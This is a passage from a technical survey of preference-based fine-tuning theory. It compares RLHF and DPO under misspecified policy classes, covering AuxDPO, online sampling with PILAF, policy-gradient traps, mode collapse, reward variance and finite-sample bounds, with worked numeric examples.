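The sum of the log-odds around a cycle of comparisons can differ from zero even when people rank the responses consistently. Suppose the log-odds are 1 that the first response beats the second, 1 that the second beats the third, and 1 that the first beats the third. Scores that fit the first two comparisons imply log-odds of 2 for the last, so no method that fits scores can match all three. The reward-modelling stage of RLHF has the same limit, and increasing the model's capacity doesn't remove it. The oracle value is also undefined in this case, because there is no true reward to define it with.

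### RLHF and DPO when the penalty is strong

Gopalan and colleagues explain the difference between the two methods by studying large β, where every good policy stays close to the reference. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the reference policy and let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y) at θ₀, which shows how a small change in each parameter affects the log-probability of y. For a single prompt, the regularised value is then approximately

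E[r(y)] + (θ − θ₀)·E[r(y) g(y)] − (β/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀)

where the expectations are over responses from the reference policy and F = E[g(y) g(y)ᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move. If F is invertible, the maximum is at

θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[r(y) g(y)]

This is one step of natural-gradient ascent, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F to account for how much the step changes the distribution rather than the parameters.

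The reward enters the formula only through E[r(y) g(y)]. If one adds to r a function δ with E[δ(y) g(y)] = 0, RLHF returns the same policy. Such functions form the null space of a matrix built from the reference policy's gradients. In the example g is (1, −1, 0), so δ can be any function that gives the first two responses the same reward. The true reward splits into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

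The first part is an implicit reward in the class, with βθ = −0.5, and RLHF's solution approaches it as β grows. The second part has no effect on RLHF's solution, but it does affect DPO's, because DPO can account for the comparisons of the third response with the other two only by changing θ.

The formula for θ* also solves a least-squares problem: it gives the implicit reward closest to r, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference policy. For large β, RLHF and DPO therefore project the true reward onto nearly the same set, but with different weights and different measures of error. They nearly agree if the compared responses come from the reference policy and the differences in reward are small, because the logistic function is almost a straight line over small differences. In the example, equal comparisons give βθ = −0.426 instead of −0.5, entirely because the logistic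 function is curved. DPO then achieves about 98% of the available improvement when β is large. With the ratio 1 : 8 : 1, βθ is still 0.314 and the policy is worse than the reference at any large β.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues derive from this picture, gives DPO a separate place to put the part of the reward that shouldn't affect the policy. Each response y in the data gets an auxiliary variable δ(y), which training adds to the implicit reward inside the logistic loss:

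−E[log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l))] + λ‖average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y)‖²

The second term penalises offsets outside the null space, since those could fit reward differences that the policy itself should fit. With unlimited data, the policy and the offsets can together represent any reward, up to an error that vanishes for large β. They then fit every pair perfectly, so the proportions of the pairs no longer affect the result. In the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5 at β = 1, whether the pairs are compared equally often or in the harmful ratio.

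That policy has a value of 1.121, 0.033 below the oracle value. AuxDPO is designed to approximate the large-β solution, and the approximation is not exact at β = 1. AuxDPO falls further short in the symmetric example by Shi and colleagues, which has rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1. The first two responses have the same true reward, so the offsets can absorb the entire reward. AuxDPO then returns the uniform policy, as DPO does, and has the same shortfall of 0.223.

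Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The test data came from RewardBench v2, which has 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, whose 12,000 multiple-choice questions they turned into pairs of a right and a wrong answer. For in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest. For out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They counted how often the model scored the preferred response above the rejected one, and reported the percentage change from the base model.

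| Model and test | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, out-of-domain | AuxDPO, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench v2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RewardBench v2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
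| Qwen3-0.6B, RewardBench v2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The base model got 25.4% right. After in-domain training, it got 46.6% right with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% right with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

These accuracies do not measure the distance from V_Π. Wills and colleagues warn that even when a policy shifts probability towards the preferred response of a pair, both responses may become less likely, so success on pairs doesn't establish that the generated responses are better. In the three-response example, every policy with θ below zero has the same accuracy, ranking the same two of the three pairs correctly, but the values of these policies range from about 0.90 to 1.154. The test with generated answers is more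 informative because it estimates an expected reward, but it includes no penalty for distance from the reference, and the best achievable score is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the mechanism in the theory. The theory assumes far more possible responses than parameters, so the null space contains many nonzero offsets. But a training set has far fewer responses than an 8-billion-parameter model has parameters, so the responses' gradients are normally linearly independent and only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. For large models, the implementation uses a soft penalty within each batch, plus a small term that keeps the offsets from vanishing. Free offsets for each example might improve accuracy in some other way, such as by absorbing mislabelled comparisons.

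Gopalan and colleagues vary the size of the policy class by training only the last 25%, 50% or 75% of a model's layers, only the last layer, or a small low-rank adapter in the last layer. They report that AuxDPO clearly outperforms DPO with the two smallest classes. This fits the theory, although AuxDPO often outperformed DPO with the larger classes too.

### Choosing the comparisons during training

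Online DPO changes the weights of the projection instead of the class, because its pairs come from the policy as it trains. This brings DPO closer to maximising V, and comparing the two gradients shows why. Write D for the difference in log-probability between two responses. The gradient of the regularised value is

½ E[(Δ − d) ∇D], with both responses drawn from the current policy

while DPO moves the parameters in the direction

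E[(σ(Δ) − σ(d)) ∇D], with pairs drawn from the data

Drawing the pairs from the current policy removes one of the two differences. The other is that DPO responds to the error in the win probability, σ(Δ) − σ(d), rather than the error in the reward difference, Δ − d. For small errors, the first is about σ′(d) times the second, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This slope is small when d is far from zero, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart.

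A sampler can compensate by choosing such pairs more often, in proportion to π(y)π(y′)/σ′(d). Since 1/σ′(d) equals 2 + e^d + e^−d, this amounts to sampling from a mixture. Part of the time, both responses come from the current policy. The rest of the time, one comes from a distribution proportional to π^(1+β) π_ref^(−β), which exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other comes from one proportional to π^(1−β) π_ref^β, which partly undoes those changes. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), which gave the method its name, proved that its gradient matches the gradient of the regularised value up to a second-order error. The practical version uses each part of the mixture half of the time and forms the two altered distributions one token at a time.

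Shi and colleagues prove a similar result that gives the size of the error. With the PILAF sampler, the online DPO loss for a prompt has the same gradient, up to a positive factor, as

−V(π) + (1/4β) E[ε (Δ − d)²]

where ε varies from pair to pair. If the rewards lie between 0 and R and no difference in implicit reward is wrong by more than m, then

|ε| ≤ m / (6√3 σ′(R + m))

The slope σ′ shrinks exponentially, so the bound grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. It is about 0.9 when R and m are both 1, but about 3 × 10^10 when both are 12, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound also depends on m, which may stay large in a restricted class however long training lasts.

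In the example with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and β = 1, online DPO does well without a special sampler. Drawing both responses from the current policy gives θ ≈ −0.87 and a value of 1.152, which is 0.002 below the oracle value. PILAF gives θ ≈ −0.73 and a value of 1.146. It does slightly worse here because it corrects only the first-order error, and the rewards differ enough for the higher-order error to matter.

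Feng and colleagues also tested the sampler on Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1. They used a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, in place of annotators and treated its reward as the true one, so they could estimate the regularised value directly. When they collected a full round of new comparisons before training on them, PILAF finished at −12.30, against −13.68 when both responses came from the current policy. When they collected new comparisons at every step, the figures were −6.42 and −7.11. The oracle value for this model is unknown, so the gains can't be expressed as a share of the shortfall. The methods were also compared at the same number of steps, so some of the gains may reflect faster training. Feng and colleagues give further theorems on PILAF's statistical efficiency, but these assume that some policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward.

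### When new comparisons help and when they do not

Shi and colleagues use two numerical examples to show that online DPO's success depends on the rewards. Both examples use β = 1, a uniform reference policy and the policy class with probabilities proportional to e^u, e^−u and 1, where u is between −2 and 2.

The first example has true rewards 12, 12 and 0. Ordinary DPO with equal comparisons returns the uniform policy, which is worth 8.0. RLHF with the true reward attains the oracle value of about 9.93, at u = 2 or u = −2. Online DPO with the PILAF sampler also ends at the uniform policy, so the new comparisons bring no improvement. The second-order error causes this. At the uniform policy all implicit rewards are equal, and (σ(12) − σ(0))/σ′(0) is about 2, so DPO responds to a reward difference of 12 as though it were 2. That isn't enough to outweigh the comparisons between the two good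 responses, which keep pulling u back to zero.

The symmetric example with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1 has a similar ratio of reward to penalty, but here DPO responds to a difference of 1 as though it were 0.92, which is close enough for online DPO with PILAF to find the best policy. From any starting policy that isn't exactly uniform, it moves to u ≈ 10 or u ≈ −10 and reaches the oracle value of 0.890, whereas ordinary DPO stays at 0.667. Dividing the rewards and β in the first example by 12 would not change the ranking of policies by value, but online DPO would then find the best one. It fails at the original scale because annotators almost always agree when rewards are 12 apart. This also makes RLHF's advantage in that example fragile, since the reward model can learn that the difference is 12 only by detecting that the worse response wins about six times in a million.

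In the second example, the true rewards are 24, 12 and 0, and the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, so RLHF and DPO tie. When each pair of responses is compared equally often, both reach u ≈ 0.76, with a value of about 15.6. Online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, reaches u = 2 and the oracle value of about 20.3. Comparisons of the second and third responses favour a lower u. In a fixed dataset this effect persists, but in online DPO it weakens because these comparisons become rarer as the policy gives the first response more often.

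Online DPO beats RLHF in this example, but the two methods use different data. Online DPO receives fresh human judgments throughout training, while RLHF fits its reward model once, to pairs that the reference policy produced. Since the two classes match, refitting the reward model to the same fresh comparisons should help RLHF in much the same way.

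## Whether policy optimisation finds the best policy in the class

Shi and colleagues' theorems for unlimited data assume that the second stage of RLHF finds the policy in Π with the highest regularised value under the fitted reward. In practice, policy optimisation starts at the reference policy and increases this value in small steps, so it may not reach that policy.

### A stationary point at the reference policy

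Gradient ascent can fail to find the best policy in the symmetric example, where the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, β = 0.1, and the probabilities are proportional to e^u, e^−u and 1. V is the same at u and −u, so its slope at u = 0 is zero. Training starts at u = 0, the uniform reference policy, so exact gradient ascent never moves, even though V rises on both sides. RLHF therefore returns the same policy as DPO, with the same shortfall of 0.223, despite having the true reward.

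Since V has a local minimum at u = 0, gradient ascent increases any small deviation from it. The slope near that point is about 0.156u. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent needs about 400 steps to get from u = 0.001 to u = 0.5, and about 850 if it starts a thousand times closer to zero.

Real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses, and the sampling noise breaks the tie between the two oracle policies. The simplest method samples one response and changes its log-probability in proportion to its reward. Starting from the uniform policy, sampling the first response raises u, sampling the second lowers it by the same amount, and sampling the third leaves it unchanged. Once u has moved, the average update pushes it further in the same direction, towards one of the oracle policies.

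Noise can also lead to a worse policy. If the rewards are changed to 1.1, 0.9 and 0, V has a peak of 0.990 at positive u and a lower one of 0.790 at negative u. Exact gradient ascent from the reference policy now finds the higher peak. But the lowest point between the peaks is at u ≈ −0.43, and with a step size of 0.5, a single draw of the second response takes u past it to −0.45. From there the average update leads to the lower peak. Smaller steps and larger batches make this less likely.

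DPO doesn't have this problem in these examples. With log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features up to a normalising constant, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent reaches its minimum. Assuming exact optimisation therefore overstates RLHF's performance more than DPO's here. For neural networks, neither objective is convex, and the comparison is less clear.

### Why a full policy class has a benign landscape

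For a single prompt, the gradient of the regularised value is

∇V = Σ π(y) A(y) ∇log π(y), where A(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − V(π)

The advantage A(y) measures how much a response's reward, after the penalty, exceeds the policy's average. In a tabular class, each response has its own parameter, and the objective's derivative with respect to that parameter is π(y)A(y). These derivatives are all zero only if every advantage is zero, which happens only at π*. In a restricted class, nonzero advantages can cancel. At the uniform policy in the symmetric example, the advantages are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, but raising u increases the probability of one good response at the same rate as it lowers the probability of the other, so the derivative is zero.

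There is also a geometric explanation. V is concave over the set of all policies, so mixing a little of π* into any other policy improves it, but a restricted class may not contain these mixtures. In the symmetric example, an equal mixture of the two oracle policies is worth 0.959, almost exactly V*, but no value of u produces this mixture.

This kind of trap requires misspecification, at least for log-linear policies and a single prompt. Suppose the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)), where φ(y) are its features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, w·φ(y). The gradient is then F(θ)(w − βθ), where F(θ) is the Fisher information matrix at the current policy. It is zero only at θ = w/β and at any other θ that gives the same policy, and sufficiently small steps never increase the distance to w/β. Gradient ascent therefore reaches π*, though perhaps slowly.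 If the reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the best-fitting weights change with the policy, and the gradient can be zero at several different policies.

The penalty matters for this result. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies exact gradient ascent on expected reward alone in the bandit problem, where a policy makes one choice and receives its reward, as when a model gives one response to a prompt. In one example, four responses have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and gradient ascent finds the best response from any starting point. If the second and third responses swap features, it can get stuck at a reward of 8. Both policy classes contain policies that give the best response with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and a linear function of the features fits the rewards about equally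 badly in both cases.

They also find a case where optimisation fails even though the features fit the rewards perfectly. The policy becomes nearly deterministic before it finds the best response, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. By the calculation above, any positive β would eventually move the policy out of this state.

Lin and colleagues prove that gradient ascent reaches the best response from any starting point if the features meet two conditions. Some weighted sum of the features must rank the responses in the same order as their rewards, and certain differences between feature vectors must not point in opposing directions. The tabular class meets both conditions. The guarantee also holds with noisy rewards for sampled responses. The class in the symmetric example fails the ranking condition, even after a small change breaks the tie, because every weighted sum scores the bad response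 midway between the good ones.

### Parameters shared across steps and prompts

Policy optimisation can get stuck for another reason when the policy makes several choices in a row. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example with two states, left and right. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right costs nothing. The policy must move right with the same probability θ in both states, and each step counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. Always moving right is best, with an expected cost of 1.2, against 5.4 for always moving left. But gradient descent on the expected cost settles at always moving left if θ starts below about 0.32.

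The gradient measures the effect of changing one action and then following the old policy. From the left state, moving right and then returning costs 6.8 in total, while staying put costs 5. Moving right is better only if the policy then stays on the right. When θ is small, the probability of two moves to the right is of order θ², so it contributes nothing to the gradient at θ = 0.

The same thing can happen in text. Suppose a policy writes two tokens, each either A or B, with the same probability of B for both. It earns 1 for AA, 2 for BB and 0 for AB or BA. Gradient ascent on expected reward converges to always writing AA whenever the probability of B starts below one third.

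To fix this, DeWeese and Qu draw a deterministic policy at random, follow it for k steps, and then draw again. The gradient then reflects the effect of a sustained change. If costs lie between −g and g and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, every stationary point is within 8γ^k g/(1 − γ) of the best deterministic policy in the class. In the two-state example, the poor solution disappears at k = 3, but the bound rules it out only from k = 14.

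The method requires the training class to contain every mixture of its deterministic policies, which restores the convexity that restricted classes usually lack. It requires more computation as k grows. DeWeese and Qu prove their results for general multi-step problems without a KL penalty, and they simulate only small examples that don't involve language models.

When prompts share parameters, an update that improves the answers to one prompt may worsen those to another, and the best compromise depends on how common each prompt is. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, call this contextual coupling and study it in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy must learn from a fixed dataset. They construct two problems with one choice per context and the same log-linear policy class. Even with infinite data and exact knowledge of each action's value, any update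 rule that uses only statistics from the dataset's own distribution fails on at least one of them, with an average loss that does not shrink over time.

The obstacle is that the dataset doesn't show how much weight each context should get. RLHF can usually weight contexts correctly because it samples new responses to prompts drawn from the distribution over which V is averaged, so this doesn't prove that RLHF fails. The result matters when users' prompts differ in their proportions from the training prompts, since the oracle policy of a restricted class depends on those proportions.

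Li and colleagues also give guarantees for multi-step problems. One of their methods fits the advantages with a weighted sum of the gradients of log π, much as natural-gradient ascent does. Its average loss over K rounds includes a term that falls as 1/√K, another that falls with more data, and an error that remains if the gradients can't express the advantages. That error vanishes when the policy and the value estimates share linear features. Their experiments use small simulated problems.

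### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when training concentrates a policy on a few responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines it when valid outputs receive a reward of 1 and invalid outputs receive 0. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference policy restricted to valid outputs, which keeps all their variety. A restricted autoregressive model may be unable to represent that distribution but can easily learn to produce one valid output.

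Dymetman tests this on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which are valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token's probability depends only on the previous token, so the last token can depend on the first only through the middle one. The reference policy produces valid sequences 35% of the time. With exact gradients and β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone.

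Gradient ascent is responsible for only part of this collapse. A bigram model can divide all its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions, but it cannot cover all nine valid sequences without also producing invalid ones. When β is small, the best policy in the class therefore concentrates on a few sequences, and the resulting loss belongs to the approximation gap. Gradient ascent misses this better policy when it narrows further to one sequence. Keeping the three in their reference proportions is just as valid and stays closer to the reference policy, so it has a higher regularised value.

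The difference in value is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the three sequences' total probability under the reference to that of the single sequence. When β is small, losing much of the variety therefore lowers the value only slightly. Dymetman judges the result more harshly because he measures distance from the full set of valid outputs. By one such measure, some bigram policy is almost twice as close to that set as the collapsed policy. However, a bigram policy chosen for its coverage of the valid outputs produces a valid output only 39% of the time, so its regularised value is much lower.

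Collapse also occurs when the class contains π*. Dymetman reports it for a model that can see both earlier tokens, and finds that starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduces it. This class has no stationary point other than π*, so the collapsed policy is not a local optimum. Training almost stops there because responses that have become rare have tiny gradients. These experiments involve only 27 sequences, so they show the mechanism but don't measure how large the effect is in language models.

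### Reward variance and the speed of training

Even when the path leads to the oracle policy, training may end long before it gets there. At the reference policy the penalty has zero gradient, and the gradient of the expected reward cannot exceed

√(variance of r̂ over sampled responses) × √E‖∇log π(y)‖²

If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, the objective is almost flat. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The theorem covers autoregressive language models in general.

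High reward variance does not guarantee progress. At the uniform policy in the symmetric example, the reward variance is 2/9 but the gradient is zero.

Razin and colleagues also tested the idea on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses, and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores without changing how it ranked responses. The sixth had perfect ranking accuracy but the lowest variance, 0.111 against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and training against it raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, but their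 direction agrees with the theory.

In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.256. RLHF with a misspecified reward model can therefore be ahead after a short run. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may fall. Razin and colleagues measured expected reward rather than the regularised value V. They found that accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less divergence from the reference policy, so some of the early advantage would disappear under V.

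Reward variance is very low when correct answers are rare, because almost every sampled response earns a reward of zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse this case in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, for linear autoregressive models with one correct response per prompt and no KL penalty. They assume that some setting of the parameters scores every correct next token above the alternatives by a margin m, so the policy class can represent the correct responses. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a form of policy gradient reaches an error of ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/m² reward evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. If the starting model does no better than random guessing, the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the length of the response. For a response of ten tokens from a vocabulary of ten, a random guess is right once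 in 10^10 attempts on average. Rewarding each correct token removes the exponential growth, because the model can then learn the tokens one at a time.

The regularised value lost through such a failure depends on β. Suppose the reference policy gives the only correct response a probability of 10^−10, and its reward is 1. At β = 0.1, even π* almost never gives that response, so a policy that never finds it loses almost nothing. At β = 0.03, π* gives it almost always and V* is about 0.31, while a policy that never finds it stays at zero.

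## Upper bounds on the shortfall with a finite number of comparisons

Upper bounds limit how much value a method can lose to sampling noise with n comparisons. Most assume that the reward class and the policy class are realisable. V_Π then equals V*, so a bound on the loss against V* is also a bound on the shortfall. Other guarantees compare the learned policy's value with V_Π or with the value of any policy that the data cover well, which remains useful when the policy class is restricted.

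### From comparisons to errors in the reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). In a language model, φ could be the output of the network without its last layer. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate ŵ of the weights. Let z be the difference between the features of two compared responses, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the dataset. With high probability,

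(ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w) ≤ C d/(γ²n)

up to a term for the level of confidence. The left-hand side is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs that annotators compared. It falls in proportion to d/n. The factor γ is 1/(2 + e^−b + e^b), where b is a limit on the size of the rewards. Raising b from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons that the bound requires by about 870, because annotators almost always agree when rewards are far apart.

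A policy's value depends on the errors for the responses it gives, which may differ from the responses in the data. Let v be the average features of a policy's responses, minus those of some fixed baseline. The error in the policy's estimated reward is at most

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The second factor measures coverage, and it is smaller when more of the comparisons involve differences in the direction of v. For a well-covered policy, the error in its estimated reward is therefore of order √(d/n).

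### Why pessimism helps

A method that maximises the estimated reward can fail even when the data cover the best policy well. Suppose a bad response appears in a single comparison and happens to win it. Maximum likelihood gives it a very high reward, and a policy that maximises this reward always chooses it. Even a million comparisons of other responses do not correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with only four responses, the maximising policy can have an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n above 1, even though the data cover the best response.

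Their remedy is pessimism, which ranks policies by a lower confidence bound on their reward. The bound is the estimated reward minus a margin that grows as coverage gets worse. Write L(π) for this lower bound and R(π) for the true expected reward. If π̂ maximises L, then for any other policy π,

R(π) − R(π̂) ≤ R(π) − L(π̂) ≤ R(π) − L(π)

The first step holds because L(π̂) is below R(π̂), and the second because π̂ maximises L. The remaining difference is at most twice the margin for π, so the bound does not depend on how well the data cover π̂. The loss is of order √(d/n) against any policy that the data cover well, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

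This guarantee requires a realisable reward class, but π* need not belong to the policy class. If the maximisation is over a restricted Π, the same three-term argument can be used to compare π̂ with every policy in Π. The value here is expected reward without the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty in ordinary RLHF acts as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses represented in the data.

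### The rates for RLHF and DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive bounds for both methods in a common setting. Rewards are linear in d_R features and lie between 0 and 1. Policies are log-linear in d_P features, and the class contains π*. With exact optimisation and good coverage, the losses in expected reward are of order

RLHF: √(d_R/n) + D

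DPO: d_P/(βn) + D

The term D is the policy bias caused by the penalty. It is at most β times the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference.

For a fixed β, the DPO term falls faster as n grows. If the reward and the policy both have dimension d, the two terms are equal at n = d/β², ignoring constants. With 100 features and β = 0.1, this happens at 10,000 comparisons. RLHF has the smaller bound until then, after which DPO does. RLHF also has the advantage when the reward has far fewer dimensions than the policy.

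Lowering β reduces the bias but raises DPO's other term, d_P/(βn). If K is the divergence in the bias, the sum d_P/(βn) + βK is smallest at β = √(d_P/(Kn)), where it equals 2√(K d_P/n). DPO with the best β therefore has the same 1/√n rate as RLHF. Nika and colleagues add that RLHF can remove the bias by setting β close to zero. For this to work, the data must cover every direction in the feature space, because an unpenalised policy is the kind that fails in the example by Zhu and colleagues.

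The difference between the 1/n and 1/√n bounds must come from the analysis, so it doesn't show that DPO learns faster than RLHF at a fixed β. If the reward and the policy use the same features and the reference policy is in the class, the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of Π. The two methods then return the same policy for any dataset, apart from the effect of limits on the size of the weights.

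When the true reward is not linear, Nika and colleagues assume that some linear reward is within ε of it for every response. RLHF's bound gains a constant 2ε, which more comparisons do not reduce. DPO's bound gains the smaller of 2ε and a term of order

β KL(π_θ*‖π*)

where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy. They argue that choosing β of order 1/√n makes this term vanish as n grows, provided the divergence stays bounded.

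DPO's extra term is the approximation gap, by the identity V* − V(π) = β KL(π‖π*). It is zero if the class contains π*, which Nika and colleagues assume in this part of their analysis. If the class lacks π*, lowering β does not remove DPO's shortfall, which grows as β falls in the symmetric example with rewards 1, 1 and 0.

RLHF's constant can also be much larger than 2ε, because maximum likelihood does not minimise the maximum reward error. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards of 0.05, 0 and 0.9. A reward of 0.82 times the feature is within about 0.08 of the true reward for every response. But if 99.5% of the comparisons are between the first two responses and the rest are between the first and third, the fitted slope is not positive, so RLHF does not favour the third response. If the reference policy also seldom gives that response, the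 loss exceeds 0.8, however many comparisons there are.

### Coverage for RLHF and DPO

The coverage condition introduced earlier limits how much more likely a response can be under any policy than under the reference policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls this global coverage and argues that DPO needs it but RLHF does not. Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference, so its constant C_local is never larger than the global constant C_global.

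Suppose that the learned reward, explicit or implicit, has an average squared error of e on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that

DPO: V* − V(π̂) is at most of order C_global √e

RLHF: V* − V(π̂) is at most of order C_local √e

In a realisable linear class, e is of order d/n, so both bounds fall as 1/√n. In a misspecified class, e approaches a positive limit, and so do both bounds.

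RLHF needs only local coverage because its second stage samples from the policy and measures the actual penalty for diverging from the reference. If the reward model's outputs lie between −M and M, the policy can gain at most 2M in estimated reward over the reference. A penalty larger than that gain would make the policy score worse than the reference on RLHF's objective, so its divergence is at most 2M/β. DPO's loss compares probabilities only for responses in the data and does not directly limit the probability of other responses.

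The counterexample has three responses, the third of which the reference policy never gives. It changes π* by multiplying the probabilities of the first two responses by e^(−s/β) and giving the leftover probability to the third. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets about 9.5%. The implicit rewards of the first two responses both fall by s, so DPO's loss stays the same, but the KL divergence becomes infinite and the value becomes minus infinity.

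A language model gives every response nonzero probability, so its loss would be finite. If the reference probability of the third response were 10^−20, putting 9.5% on it would still add about 0.42 to the penalty at β = 0.1. The theorem shows that such a policy fits the data, but not that gradient descent would find it.

Local coverage can also be poor. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, an RLHF policy can make a response up to e^20 (about 500 million) times as likely as the reference does. The KL penalty only weakly limits such increases. For example, raising a response's probability from 10^−20 under the reference to 1% multiplies it by 10^18, but the KL divergence is only about 0.4. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF therefore cannot match the guarantee of explicit pessimism, which requires coverage of only one good policy.

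### Faster rates with a KL penalty

Bounds of order √(d/n) treat an error in the reward as an equal loss in value. With the penalty, small errors cost much less, since V is flat at its maximum. An error of size e in the reward shifts the log-probabilities by about e/β, and the resulting loss is of order e²/β. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, make this exact enough to bound the loss of the policy that is optimal for r̂:

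V* − V(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E[variance of r̂ − r]

The variance is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some mixture of r and r̂, and the expectation is over prompts. Errors that are the same for every response have no effect. Since the squared error is of order d/n, the loss is of order d/(βn).

To get this rate, Zhao and colleagues collect comparisons in two rounds. The first round compares responses from the reference policy until the fitted reward is within β of the true reward for every response. This takes a number of comparisons proportional to D²/β², where D measures how well the reference policy covers the reward class. They then train an intermediate policy on the fitted reward and collect comparisons of its responses. Its probabilities are within a constant factor of those that matter for the final policy, so the second round needs about d/(βε) comparisons for a loss of ε, with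 no coverage factor. Both numbers also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

The analysis assumes a realisable reward class and exact optimisation over all policies. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for small losses and β below 1/4. In the worst case, no method can guarantee a loss much smaller than

the minimum of d/(βn) and √(d/n)

where d now stands for a more general measure of the size of the reward class. These are the two rates that Nika and colleagues assign to DPO and RLHF. The number of comparisons relative to d/β² determines which one applies, and it does so for any method. With fewer than d/β² comparisons the penalty is too weak to help, and the loss falls as 1/√n. With more, it falls as 1/n.

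The 1/n rate does not hold for every restricted class. In the symmetric example, the two best policies are far apart, and a small error in the reward can make RLHF choose the wrong one. With β = 0.1, rewards of 1.01, 0.99 and 0, and 10,000 comparisons divided equally among the pairs, the reward model ranks the second response above the first about a quarter of the time, and each such mistake produces a shortfall of 0.02. If the difference between the first two rewards shrinks as 1/√n, the chance of a mistake stays constant, so the expected shortfall also falls only as 1/√n.

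### A finite number of prompts

RLHF also trains on a limited set of prompts, which is another source of error. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study this error separately by assuming that the true rewards are known. In their theorem, n is the number of prompts, so the result does not give the number of comparisons a reward model needs.

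Li, Yi and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear and that the policies have the matching form, π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)) up to normalisation. If the prompts are varied enough to cover every direction of the feature space, the only stationary point in the region they study is the true parameter vector, and the loss is zero with high probability. Otherwise some directions remain undetermined. If the uncovered part of any response's features shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, they prove that the loss against V* is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

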